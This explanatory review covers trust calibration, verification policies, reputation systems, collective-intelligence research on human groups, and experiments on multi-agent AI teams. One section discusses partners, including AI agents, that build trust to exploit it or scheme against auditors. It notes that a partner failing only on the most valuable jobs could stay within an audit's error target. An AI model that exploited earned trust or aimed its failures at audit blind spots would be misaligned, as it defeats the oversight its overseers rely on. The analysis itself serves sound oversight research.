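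Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of error on each step of a 20-step task, and each check takes as much work as two steps. If the agent's work is checked after every step, the total work equals about 63 steps. With a single check at the end, it equals about 61, because the agent often has to redo everything. With a check every five steps, it equals about 36. The best interval between checks is shorter for less reliable agents. In a 16-step image-editing task, the model in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) places a check at nearly every step once the chance of getting a step right falls to 0.70 or below.

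### Learning from a track record

Nobody knows a new partner's $p$, so the team member has to estimate it from experience. The usual tool is the *beta distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible value of $p$ is. A *uniform prior* treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimated chance that the next piece of work is right is

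$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

Four straight successes give 5/6, or about 0.83, which passes the 0.80 threshold. Passing 0.95 takes nineteen. With one failure on record, it takes eight successes to pass 0.80, since seven give exactly 0.80, and 38 to pass 0.95. Each failure thus cancels four successes when the stakes are lower and nineteen when they are higher. Here the arithmetic alone makes trust easier to lose than to gain, as people often remark.

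The prior matters a good deal when there are so few observations. A uniform prior means expecting a stranger to be right half the time. A manager who knows that the supplier's other products work well could reasonably start with a higher estimate, and might accept low-stakes work from the first day.

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applies this formula to online marketplaces, where buyers need to judge sellers they have never dealt with. The system adds up good and bad feedback from many users, and can discount each report according to the reputation of whoever gave it. If an adviser has a thousand good ratings and no bad ones, a favourable report from them counts almost as much as a success seen first-hand. If the adviser has three good and three bad ratings, the report counts about 0.29 times as much as a first-hand success, and if the adviser has no ratings, it counts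 for nothing. Adding up feedback assumes that the reports are independent, so a team must not count the same experience twice because two members passed it on.

### Trust as more than a probability

Jøsang and Ismail's system followed earlier attempts to represent trust in software. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Stephen Marsh proposed a model in which each agent assigns every other agent a general level of trust between −1 and 1. To decide whether to cooperate in a particular situation, the agent multiplies this number by the situation's importance and by what it stands to gain. It cooperates if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises with the perceived risk and falls with the partner's perceived competence. Agents can also have different dispositions. An optimist judges a partner by its best past experience with that partner, a pessimist by its worst, and a realist by the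 average.

Marsh's model already had a reliance threshold and allowed trust to vary with the situation. Its weakness is that its trust values have no fixed meaning. Two agents may both have a trust value of 0.7 and mean different things by it, and nobody can check that value against a partner's record as they could a probability.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, working from cognitive science, argued that trusting a partner with a task means holding several beliefs about the partner, rather than assigning a single probability. The chief beliefs are that the partner is able to do the task, is willing to do it, and will have the opportunity. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of these beliefs. The trusting agent then compares the expected results of delegating the task, doing it alone and leaving it undone.

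For a single decision, only the product of the separate beliefs matters. Suppose one reviewer agent has the skill but often lacks access to the files it needs, another has full access but little skill, and the product is 0.8 for both. The threshold rule treats them alike. But a manager can fix the first agent's problem by changing its permissions, and its earlier record is then a poor guide to how it will perform. Separate beliefs are useful when someone can act on the reasons for a partner's failures, but they are harder to estimate because a record of successes and failures doesn't show which condition was missing.

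### What a check teaches

The threshold rule accounts for the error that a check might catch but not for what the check would reveal about the partner. An agent that is right only 70% of the time still has a 24% chance of getting its first four reports right, and a manager who follows the rule at the lower stakes would then stop checking. If errors in unchecked work never come to light, the manager will keep losing an average of 1.5 per report, compared with 1 for checking.

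Decision theorists define the *expected value of information* from a check as the expected payoff from choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff from choosing without it. If no possible result would change the decision, this value is zero.

After four straight successes at the lower stakes, the manager's expected loss from accepting the next report is 5/6, which is 1/6 less than the loss from checking it. But a check has a one-in-six chance of revealing an error, which would lower the estimate to 5/7 and lead the manager to resume checking. Doing so would reduce the expected loss by about 0.43 on each later report. Given the one-in-six chance of finding an error, the expected reduction is about 0.07 per later report, so the extra check is worthwhile if at least three more reports are coming.

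At the higher stakes, the same four successes leave the manager's estimate far below 0.95. One more test on an old case with a known answer would move the estimate to 6/7 or 5/7, and the manager would keep checking either way, so that test has no value on its own. Fifteen more tests might be worth running, since fifteen successes would change the decision. An optimal policy has to weigh such runs against the number of jobs still to come, so a benchmark that scores AI models against an optimal policy is harder to pass than the simple threshold suggests.

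Teams often have a fallible check that takes few resources and a dependable one that takes many. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study how to combine the two. The fallible check gives each piece of work a score $W$ between 0 and 1, and if the score is calibrated, $W$ is the probability that the work is right. The expected loss is then $a(1-W)$ from accepting the work and $bW$ from rejecting it, where $a$ is the loss from accepting wrong work, $b$ is the loss from rejecting right work, and using the dependable check counts as a loss of 1. With $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the best policy is to accept the work when $W$ is above 0.80, reject it when $W$ is below 0.25, and use the dependable check in between.

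A checker can be calibrated but lack resolution. If it gives every piece of work the same score of 0.7, it saves nothing, because every score falls in the middle band. The scores also need to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on small Sudoku puzzles that a language model filled in one digit at a time. With the expensive check on every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 expensive checks per puzzle. With their policy, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87. With the cheap check alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest set of mathematics problems, the cheap scores were less decisive, and the policy lost more accuracy while avoiding fewer expensive checks (60% with 2 expensive checks per problem, against 63.5% with 2.8).

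### Reliable at what?

A single estimate of $p$ can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the release manager and the reviewer agent disagree about 100 changes, and one of them is right each time. Half the changes involve arithmetic, where the agent is right in 80% of the disagreements. The other half involve two processes that run at once, where the manager is right in 80%. Always following the agent gives 50 correct decisions, and so does always overruling it. Following it only on the arithmetic changes and overruling it on the rest gives 80.

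*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of comparison to define good reliance. The paper's *reliance level* is how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher, and is 50 in the example. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, here 80. The gap of 30 is the expected value of that information.

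They then split a person's shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases. A manager who follows the agent on 50 changes picked at random follows it the right number of times but gets only 50 decisions right, so the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. A manager who follows it on all the arithmetic and half of the rest gets 65 right, which is the best possible score for someone who follows the agent 75% of the time, so the whole shortfall is reliance loss.

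The distinction changed the interpretation of at least one experiment. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from a law-school entrance test, and suspected that explanations of the advice led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people over-relied, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so telling these people to trust the AI less would probably have done little good. The main benchmark in the reanalysis fits the observed answers too closely and so overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

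People also let their trust in one partner affect their trust in another. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen et al., 2023) describes a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones that identified targets. In one condition, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Participants who knew this still checked the three perfect drones more often than participants did when all four were perfect, although the extra checks were unnecessary under the threshold rule.

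### From trust to team ability

In the models so far, one member decides about another's work. When several members answer the same question, their trust in one another determines how much each answer counts. *Condorcet's jury theorem*, from 1785, covers the simplest case, in which voters judge independently and are equally likely to be right. If each voter's probability of being right is above one half, the majority in a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

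Equal votes can be a mistake when abilities differ. Suppose three independent members have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792$$

The team does worse than its best member because the two weaker members are sometimes both wrong and outvote the expert. Experiments have found that AI teams dilute expertise in a similar way.

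The team can fix this by weighting each vote by the *log-odds* that the voter is correct, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For independent voters and two equally likely answers, these weights give the best possible chance of a correct verdict. The expert's weight is about 2.20 and the others' are 0.41 each, so the expert always outvotes them and the team matches the expert's accuracy of 0.9. This meets the standard of strong synergy, but only by matching the best member, because the other two votes never change the result.

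If three team members have accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65 and their errors are independent, the majority is right 74.1% of the time. Deferring to the best member would lower the team's accuracy by about four percentage points. The members' log-odds weights are about 0.85, 0.62 and 0.62, so any two members outweigh the third, and weighted voting gives the same result as majority voting.

The weights need not be exact, because miscalibrated trust harms a team only when it changes who wins a vote. In the first team, if the others rate the expert's accuracy at only 0.75, its weight is 1.10, which is still more than the other two combined, so the team's accuracy doesn't change. If they rate it at 0.65, the other two together can outvote the expert, and the team's accuracy falls to 0.792.

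### When partners share their errors

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for AI agents built on the same model or given the same documents. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how often a majority of nine voters is wrong when each errs 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If something such as a bad source misleads them all in one case in ten, and each then errs with probability 0.8, the majority's error rate rises to 11.57%. A single voter would err in 26% of cases under the same conditions, so voting removes a little over half of a single voter's errors, compared with about 90% when the voters err independently.

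Shared errors also change which verdicts a team should check. In this model, checking the closest votes, about a quarter of all cases, lowers the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking the same number at random. But if the shared failure misleads each voter with probability 0.9, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time. Checking close votes then gives an error rate of 9.98%, slightly worse than the 9.41% from checking at random, while a rule that starts with the unanimous votes gives 6.73%. These results are exact, but the model is invented, and they assume that the checker isn't misled by the same source. To use them, a team would need records of how often its unanimous verdicts are wrong.

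Two members can also rely on the same evidence, even if they make no mistakes in common. Suppose an AI model gives a 0.8 probability that a change is faulty, and a human reviewer, who identifies faulty and sound changes correctly 80% of the time, also calls it faulty. If their judgements are independent given the truth, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.94. If both have read the same lines of code and the model has already extracted everything in them, the probability should stay at 0.8. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that a standard way of combining human and machine judgements counts such shared evidence twice, even when the model's probabilities are perfect.

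In one test, people and a classifier labelled the same images, and the best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best team. In a second test, the model saw photographs of skin lesions, while a simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and where the lesion was. The best-calibrated model did produce the best team in this test.

### Calibrated members, uncalibrated team

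A team can do worse than its weakest member even if every member reports honest, calibrated probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that this happens in some situations under any fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member.

A small invented example shows how. Two reviewers give the probability that each of 20 changes is faulty:

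| Number of changes | Actual state | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | faulty | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | faulty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | sound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | sound | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both reviewers are calibrated. Of the 15 changes that A rates at 0.8, 12 are faulty, and of the five it rates at 0.4, two are. Each reviewer alone classifies 15 of the 20 changes correctly. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.6 wherever they disagree, so the team calls all six of those changes faulty and gets only 12 of the 20 right. Following the more confident reviewer gives the same result. Anyone who had kept a record of both reviewers on the same changes would know that, for this pair, disagreement means the change is sound, and using that rule would get 18 right.

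A's estimate of 0.8 is correct on average but badly wrong in the cases where B's estimate is 0.4. Peng and colleagues allow one exception to their theorem, which is when a calibrated member is completely certain. Nothing the others know can make that member wrong, so a team can safely let one member decide and another override only obvious errors. Otherwise, a guarantee requires either independence, as in the jury theorem, or data on how the members' judgements are related.

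Salahshour (2026), in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about when a second member is worth listening to at all. In the model, two senders may transmit two bits in total to a receiver who must answer a yes-or-no question. Both see the same clue, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and each also sees a private bit that is useless alone. With probability $\rho$ the two private bits are linked, so that they differ exactly when the clue is wrong. Otherwise they are unrelated. Compared with giving both bits to one sender, the most that a team can gain is

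$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\bigl(0,\ \rho - (1 - 2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

If the clue is wrong 10% of the time, a partner adds nothing until $\rho$ exceeds 0.8. At 0.9 a partner adds five percentage points, and at 1 the pair makes no errors. Each sender's accuracy and calibration are the same at every value of $\rho$, so testing the senders separately cannot reveal $\rho$.

Salahshour also tried to predict from separate records which pairs of text classifiers would beat the better one alone. Under a rule that assumed independence, 64 teams qualified, with an average expected gain of 1.7 points. All 64 did worse than their better classifier alone, by an average of 6.2 points. Measuring pairs together avoids this problem but requires data. In the five-point example, 32 shared cases are enough to learn how to read the two messages, but a statistical test would confirm the team's advantage only 6% of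 the time with that many cases, compared with 90% of the time with 512.

Sometimes it makes sense to give each case to a single member. Nalisnick and colleagues show that whoever assigns the cases must then know which cases each member handles better. If the assigner can predict a human expert's judgement in fine detail, the expert is hardly needed. But if the expert's advantage comes from something the assigner can't see, such as a conversation with the patient, some cases will go to the wrong member. A less drastic option is for the AI to give advice only when it helps. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that can withhold its recommendation. The paper evaluates this adviser by the team's expected loss, given how the person tends to respond, so correct advice that the person would reject has no value.

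### Partners that change or deceive

All these estimates rest on past behavior, and a partner may change. A supplier can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. A partner may also build trust in order to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. A seller who knew that buyers stop checking after nineteen good deals could cheat on the twentieth.

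One reply is to give old evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of past feedback by a *forgetting factor* each time a new report arrives. Without forgetting, a partner with 100 straight successes would need 25 straight failures for its trust estimate to fall below 0.80. With a factor of 0.9, two are enough. The drawback is that such a short memory limits how high trust can rise. Even an endless run of successes gives an estimate of only 0.917, so a team with this setting would never stop checking its payments work.

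Giving older evidence less weight helps more with honest changes in behaviour than with fraud, because a cheat may deal honestly nineteen times and need to defraud someone only once. Jøsang and Ismail's system can also give more weight to feedback from large transactions, which makes it harder to build a reputation on small deals and then use it to cheat on a large one. The system assumes that nobody can return under a new name, so it has no defence against a cheat who does.

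Random audits are a stronger reply, because a partner can't tell which piece of work someone will check. Kiyani and colleagues' policy sometimes requires the thorough check even when the quick score looks decisive, and adjusts its thresholds based on the results. They prove that it keeps the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection near chosen targets without assuming anything about how the partner behaves, so in theory it also covers partners that drift or scheme.

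However, the guarantee is loose because it allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin. When one in ten apparently safe pieces is audited, one term in that margin is still about 0.30 after 1,000 wrong outputs. Error rates in the experiments settled near the target of 0.15, but the experiments used a language model doing mathematics or Sudoku and did not test a partner trying to beat the auditor. The guarantee also concerns the average over all cases and counts every error equally, so a partner that failed only on the few most valuable jobs could do great damage while staying within the target. A team worried about this would have to audit valuable work more often or check all of it.

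## Tests of general ability in human groups

The voting models above predict how often a team will answer one kind of question correctly. A team that is good at one kind of work may be poor at another, so psychologists have asked whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. They call this general ability *collective intelligence* and look for it with a method that earlier psychologists developed for individuals.

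### From one person's scores to a group's

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman documented that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on most others. Scores on different tasks could instead have been negatively correlated, for example if practising one skill meant neglecting the rest. Spearman's method, *factor analysis*, is a way to find a few underlying quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. In a typical battery of intelligence tests, the first factor accounts for 30–50% of the variance in people's scores, and the second accounts for much less. Psychologists call the first factor general intelligence, or *g*. It can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated with a test that takes an hour or less, and the estimate predicts school grades and success in many jobs.

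Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied the method to groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. In their first study, 40 randomly assembled groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed out a difficult text. The researchers chose these tasks because they require different kinds of coordination. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

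All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, with an average of 0.28. The first factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next factor accounted for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups with two to five members, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%.

The figure of 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If $k$ tasks all correlate with one another at $r$, the first factor's share of the variance is

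$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28 between them, the first factor explains 42% of the variance. It would explain 20% if the tasks were unrelated, though chance alone could raise that to about 28% by the threshold that Woolley and colleagues used. Their groups therefore differed in something general, but the tasks were only loosely related.

Predicting how well a group will do on a further task is a harder test of *c*. Performance at checkers correlated at 0.52 with a group's *c* score, 0.18 with its members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the intelligence of its cleverest member. In the second study, the final task was to design and build a model house, garage and pool from limited materials under a strict building code. Performance on this task correlated at 0.28 with *c* and 0.18 with average intelligence, a smaller difference than for checkers.

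### What went with a high score

Woolley and colleagues found that cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. Groups did better if their members scored well on *Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, a test of social sensitivity in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. They did worse if a few people did most of the talking, which the researchers measured in some groups with electronic badges. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Individual intelligence mattered less than these factors.

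*High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) looked for the same patterns in 29 groups of Australian university students. The table compares the original studies' correlations with *c* to the later study's correlations with the total score on a battery of group tests.

| Characteristic of the group | Woolley and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.27 |
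| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Average individual intelligence | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Highest individual intelligence | 0.19 | 0.30 |

None of the later correlations is statistically significant, and Rowe and colleagues conclude that the first three characteristics have little or no relationship with collective intelligence. That conclusion seems too strong for social sensitivity, because the correlation is almost identical to the original one and, with only 29 groups, would have had to reach about 0.37 to be significant. The result for speaking turns is a more serious failure to replicate, since the correlation has the opposite sign.

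There is also some doubt about what the eyes test measures. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that many people score near the maximum and that scores depend partly on vocabulary. If so, some of the apparent social sensitivity may be verbal ability.

Even if equal speaking time helps a group, its members' votes need not count equally. The group may need to hear from everyone to find out whose judgement deserves the most weight.

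### Whether there is one factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples totalling 487 groups. They concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Some tasks were barely or negatively correlated with the others. Their simulations also showed that separating individual from group differences in another way could remove most of the common variance.

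*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a review of 19 samples, only partly supports this criticism. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks that could be checked, 163 were positive, though most of these were below 0.30. On average, *c* explained about 30% of the variance in a task, well below the 50% that some statisticians require of a factor. But *g* also explained about 30% in an ordinary intelligence test that 85 people took individually, so rejecting *c* on this ground would mean rejecting *g* in that test too.

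The first factor's share of the variance proves little by itself. In one study in the review, Barlow and Dennis tested 86 groups that communicated only by text and concluded that there was no general factor. Their first factor accounted for 42% of the variance, almost as much as in the original studies. However, they used only three tasks, for which the share can never be below 33%, and just half of the correlations were positive. Text communication doesn't seem to fully explain this result, because the original team had groups work by text chat in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* and did find a factor. It accounted for 41% of the variance across eight tasks, which is much harder to reach by chance than 42% across three.

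A two-factor model fitted the data from the 29 Australian groups better than a one-factor model. One factor covered reasoning, brainstorming and memory, and the other covered vocabulary. This is weak evidence against a single factor, because neither model fitted well and the difference between them fell just short of statistical significance. In addition, two of the five tests measured vocabulary, so their scores would tend to correlate anyway.

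The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of these statistics. Blanchard and colleagues report that Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared earlier experiments and found a single factor only for *well-structured* tasks, which have one correct solution and a clear way to reach it. Open-ended tasks and tasks involving conflicting interests needed several factors. A group that is good at puzzles may therefore be no better than others at negotiating.

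### Whether it is just the members' own ability

A general factor in group performance could simply reflect the intelligence of the members, as Bates and Gupta (2016) argue in *Smart groups of smart people*. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, compared with about 2% in the original studies, where the correlation was 0.15. They also found no significant effect of social sensitivity, turn-taking or the proportion of women.

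Different tasks could explain some of this gap. Bates and Gupta relied more on items from established intelligence tests, where individual ability should matter more than in typing or planning a shopping trip. The Australian results fit this explanation, since members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with their group's score on visual pattern puzzles but at only 0.24 with its total score.

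Task choice can't fully explain the difference in correlations, however. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, individuals and groups both solved puzzles from the same test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, and the correlation between members' average score and their group's score was only 0.19. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference as large as that between 0.19 and 0.69, even with so few groups. The groups in the original study may have had more similar average abilities, in which case ability would explain less of the variation in group scores.

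The 2021 review by Rowe and colleagues also compared how well the two measures predict a group's performance on a separate, later task. The average correlation was 0.26 for *c* (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.06 for members' average intelligence (−0.08 to 0.20). This looks like a clear win for *c*, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Woolley and colleagues had produced all but one of the samples behind the figure for *c*.
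- The separate results for *c* ranged from −0.15, for learning in video-game teams over six months, to 0.58, for learning in a coordination game.
- Three earlier meta-analyses, with other groups and tasks, put the correlation between members' average intelligence and group performance at 0.28, about as high as the figure for *c*.
- Some 80% of the samples had too few groups to detect correlations of this size reliably.

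The review also reports that the original team reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. That pattern is worrying, although the partial failures presumably include the attempt by Bates and Gupta, who found a strong first factor and disputed only its source.

### The pooled reply

The original team replied directly to Crede and Howardson in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018), and later with more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. These figures were close to the original ones, in a sample seven times as large.

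Riedl and colleagues also ranked the predictors of *c*. The strongest was how a group worked together, followed by its members' individual skill and then the make-up of the group, such as the proportion of women. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how a group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill. This ranking contradicts Bates and Gupta, but it also gives members' skill a larger role than the 2010 paper suggested.

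The pooled sample settles whether the results on the team's own tests were due to chance, but it cannot resolve the dispute with outside researchers. As Rowe and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper, it contains only studies that used the team's own online test battery. If the choice of tasks determines whether individual ability matters, pooling studies that use the same kinds of task will not show that effect.

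The estimate for teamwork is also only predictive, but a manager who wants a better team needs to know about causes. Researchers can only measure teamwork while a group is working, so the group's success may affect the measurement. For example, members of a group that is solving its puzzles easily may share the talking because nobody feels the need to take over. To find out whether better teamwork raises *c*, an experimenter would have to change how some randomly chosen groups work and then test all the groups.

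More recently, members of the original team have moved away from a simple one-factor model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data from the same number of studies, people and groups. The best model had separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning, arranged in a hierarchy. It did especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to learn how to work together. The COHUMAIN framework attributes these same three functions to any intelligent system, so the result gives some empirical support to the functional account of group agency.

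### What a common factor would mean

If *c* is real, some groups are consistently better than others across a range of tasks, and a short test can help identify them. The test would not help much with any single decision. Suppose a firm tests two project teams and gives the next job to the one with the higher *c* score. With a correlation of 0.26 and scores that follow a bell curve, it would pick the better team about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

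A high *c* score does not show strong synergy. If every group in a study scored ten points below its best member on every task, and the best members' own scores were consistent across tasks, the groups' scores would be consistent too. A factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though each group would have done better to let its best member work alone. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, treats work on *c* and work on synergy as separate lines of research.

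The factor might reflect one person's work. Rowe and colleagues note in their 2021 review that the studies generally did not control for how much each member took part. A group in which the same able person did every task would score consistently high, with the others contributing only their willingness to rely on that person.

A common factor does not show that a group has a mind or a goal of its own. The researchers set the goals in the experiments, and factor analysis describes differences between groups, not what happens within them. A group can score high even if its members never meet. In a study described in the 2021 review, Kosinski and colleagues gave people an intelligence test individually, then randomly combined them into imaginary groups and used the most common answer to each question as the group's answer. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while the imaginary groups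 of twelve averaged 145.

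## Experiments on whether teams of AI agents outdo their best member

Most studies of collective intelligence in human groups did not test whether a group beats its best member. This is easy to test with AI teams, because a researcher can run each model alone on the same questions and measure how much computation each model and the team use. The result depends on whether the work splits into separate parts, how the members weigh one another's contributions, and how much computation the single model gets.

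### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to study whether agents in a team coordinate at all, which is helpful to know before asking whether the team is better than its members. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others are playing.

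Agents that all behave alike will usually fail. Suppose ten agents have a target of 127. If everyone guesses 12, the total is 120, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 13, the total is 130, which is too high, and the group can go back and forth forever. To succeed, the agents have to differ, for example with seven guessing 13 and three guessing 12. Earlier research found that groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

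Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly halving the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The "think about others" prompt kept the characters and told each agent to consider what the others might guess and adjust its guess to complement theirs.

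To measure coordination, Riedl used *information decomposition*, which separates the kinds of information that several sources give about an outcome. Two thermometers in the same room give *redundant* information about the temperature, since either one would do. Two switches that control the same staircase lamp give *synergistic* information. Knowing the position of one switch is no help in working out whether the lamp is on, but knowing both settles it. (This is a different sense of "synergy" from the weak and strong synergy described earlier.)

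For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, the decomposition is

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

The left-hand side is how much learning both sources reduces uncertainty about $Y$, in bits. Red is the redundant part, Syn is the synergistic part, and each Un is information that only one source provides. Researchers can measure how much information each source provides alone and how much both provide together, but that gives three equations for four unknowns, so they also have to choose a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the two individual amounts. If one source alone provides 0.3 bits, the other provides 0.2 and both together provide 0.6, then redundancy is 0.2, the unique parts are 0.1 and 0, and synergy is 0.3.

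Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour *emergent*, or more than the sum of its parts, only if those parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They acknowledge that redundancy has several rival definitions, none of which is best for every purpose, so two researchers could find different amounts of synergy in the same data. A full decomposition is also impractical for six or more sources because the number of terms grows so fast.

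For the ten agents, Riedl therefore used simpler tests. One of them looks at the whole group:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ (its total minus the target), and $X_{k,t}$ is the gap between agent $k$'s guess and an equal share of the target. If $S$ is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. The formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it, so a negative $S$ does not rule out synergy.

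Riedl found signs of synergy with all three prompts, but they were weak on this test. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed it individually at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from statistics that combine all the groups. In a test of pairs of agents, 32% of groups showed synergy. It was least common with the "think about others" prompt (18%, against 37% with the plain prompt). However, in a stricter analysis, which removed what agents would produce by halving the range independently, only groups with that prompt still showed synergy.

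The "think about others" prompt had a clearer effect on roles. Agents in those groups were the most likely to differ in lasting ways, with some guessing consistently higher than others. The guesses of three agents also helped predict the group's next error, but were essentially no help with the plain and persona prompts. The choice of characters in a group made no detectable difference.

Despite these roles, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl also measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds and found that neither predicted success alone. Only their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), meaning that the more a group had of one, the more strongly the other predicted success. A natural interpretation is that the agents must agree on which way the total should move but differ in how far each moves. This is a correlation within a single game, though,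 and something else may have raised both synergy and success.

Telling agents to think about each other can even lower their success rate. In a smaller set of experiments with Qwen3, a reasoning model, the success rate rose from 51% with the plain prompt to 71% with personas, then fell to 58% when the prompt also told agents to consider the others. Qwen3 tended to keep reconsidering what the other agents might be doing, and Riedl had to tell it to repeat its last guess when this happened.

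The game can't show that a team beats its best member, and Riedl doesn't claim it does. A single agent that could name the total itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The game is hard only because ten agents have to produce the total together.

### Finding the expert and using the expert

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues directly compare teams with their members. Each of four models first answers alone. The models then share their answers, discuss them for four rounds without set roles, and answer again individually. The majority answer becomes the team's. In one condition, the researchers tell the team which member is the expert on the question.

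The table shows results on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, with each team's best member listed first. The benchmarks cover academic subjects (MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), short factual questions (SimpleQA), very hard exam questions (HLE) and mathematics (MATH-500).

| Benchmark | Members | Best member alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
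|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text only) | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
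| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline result is that teams score 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. These figures are for teams that were not told which member was the expert, and they use the stricter standard described earlier (the last column of the table). On HLE, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1%. Against the single model with the highest overall score, the same teams trailed by 10.5 points on MATH-500 but by only 0.5 to 2 points on four benchmarks, which is close to a tie with 100 questions.

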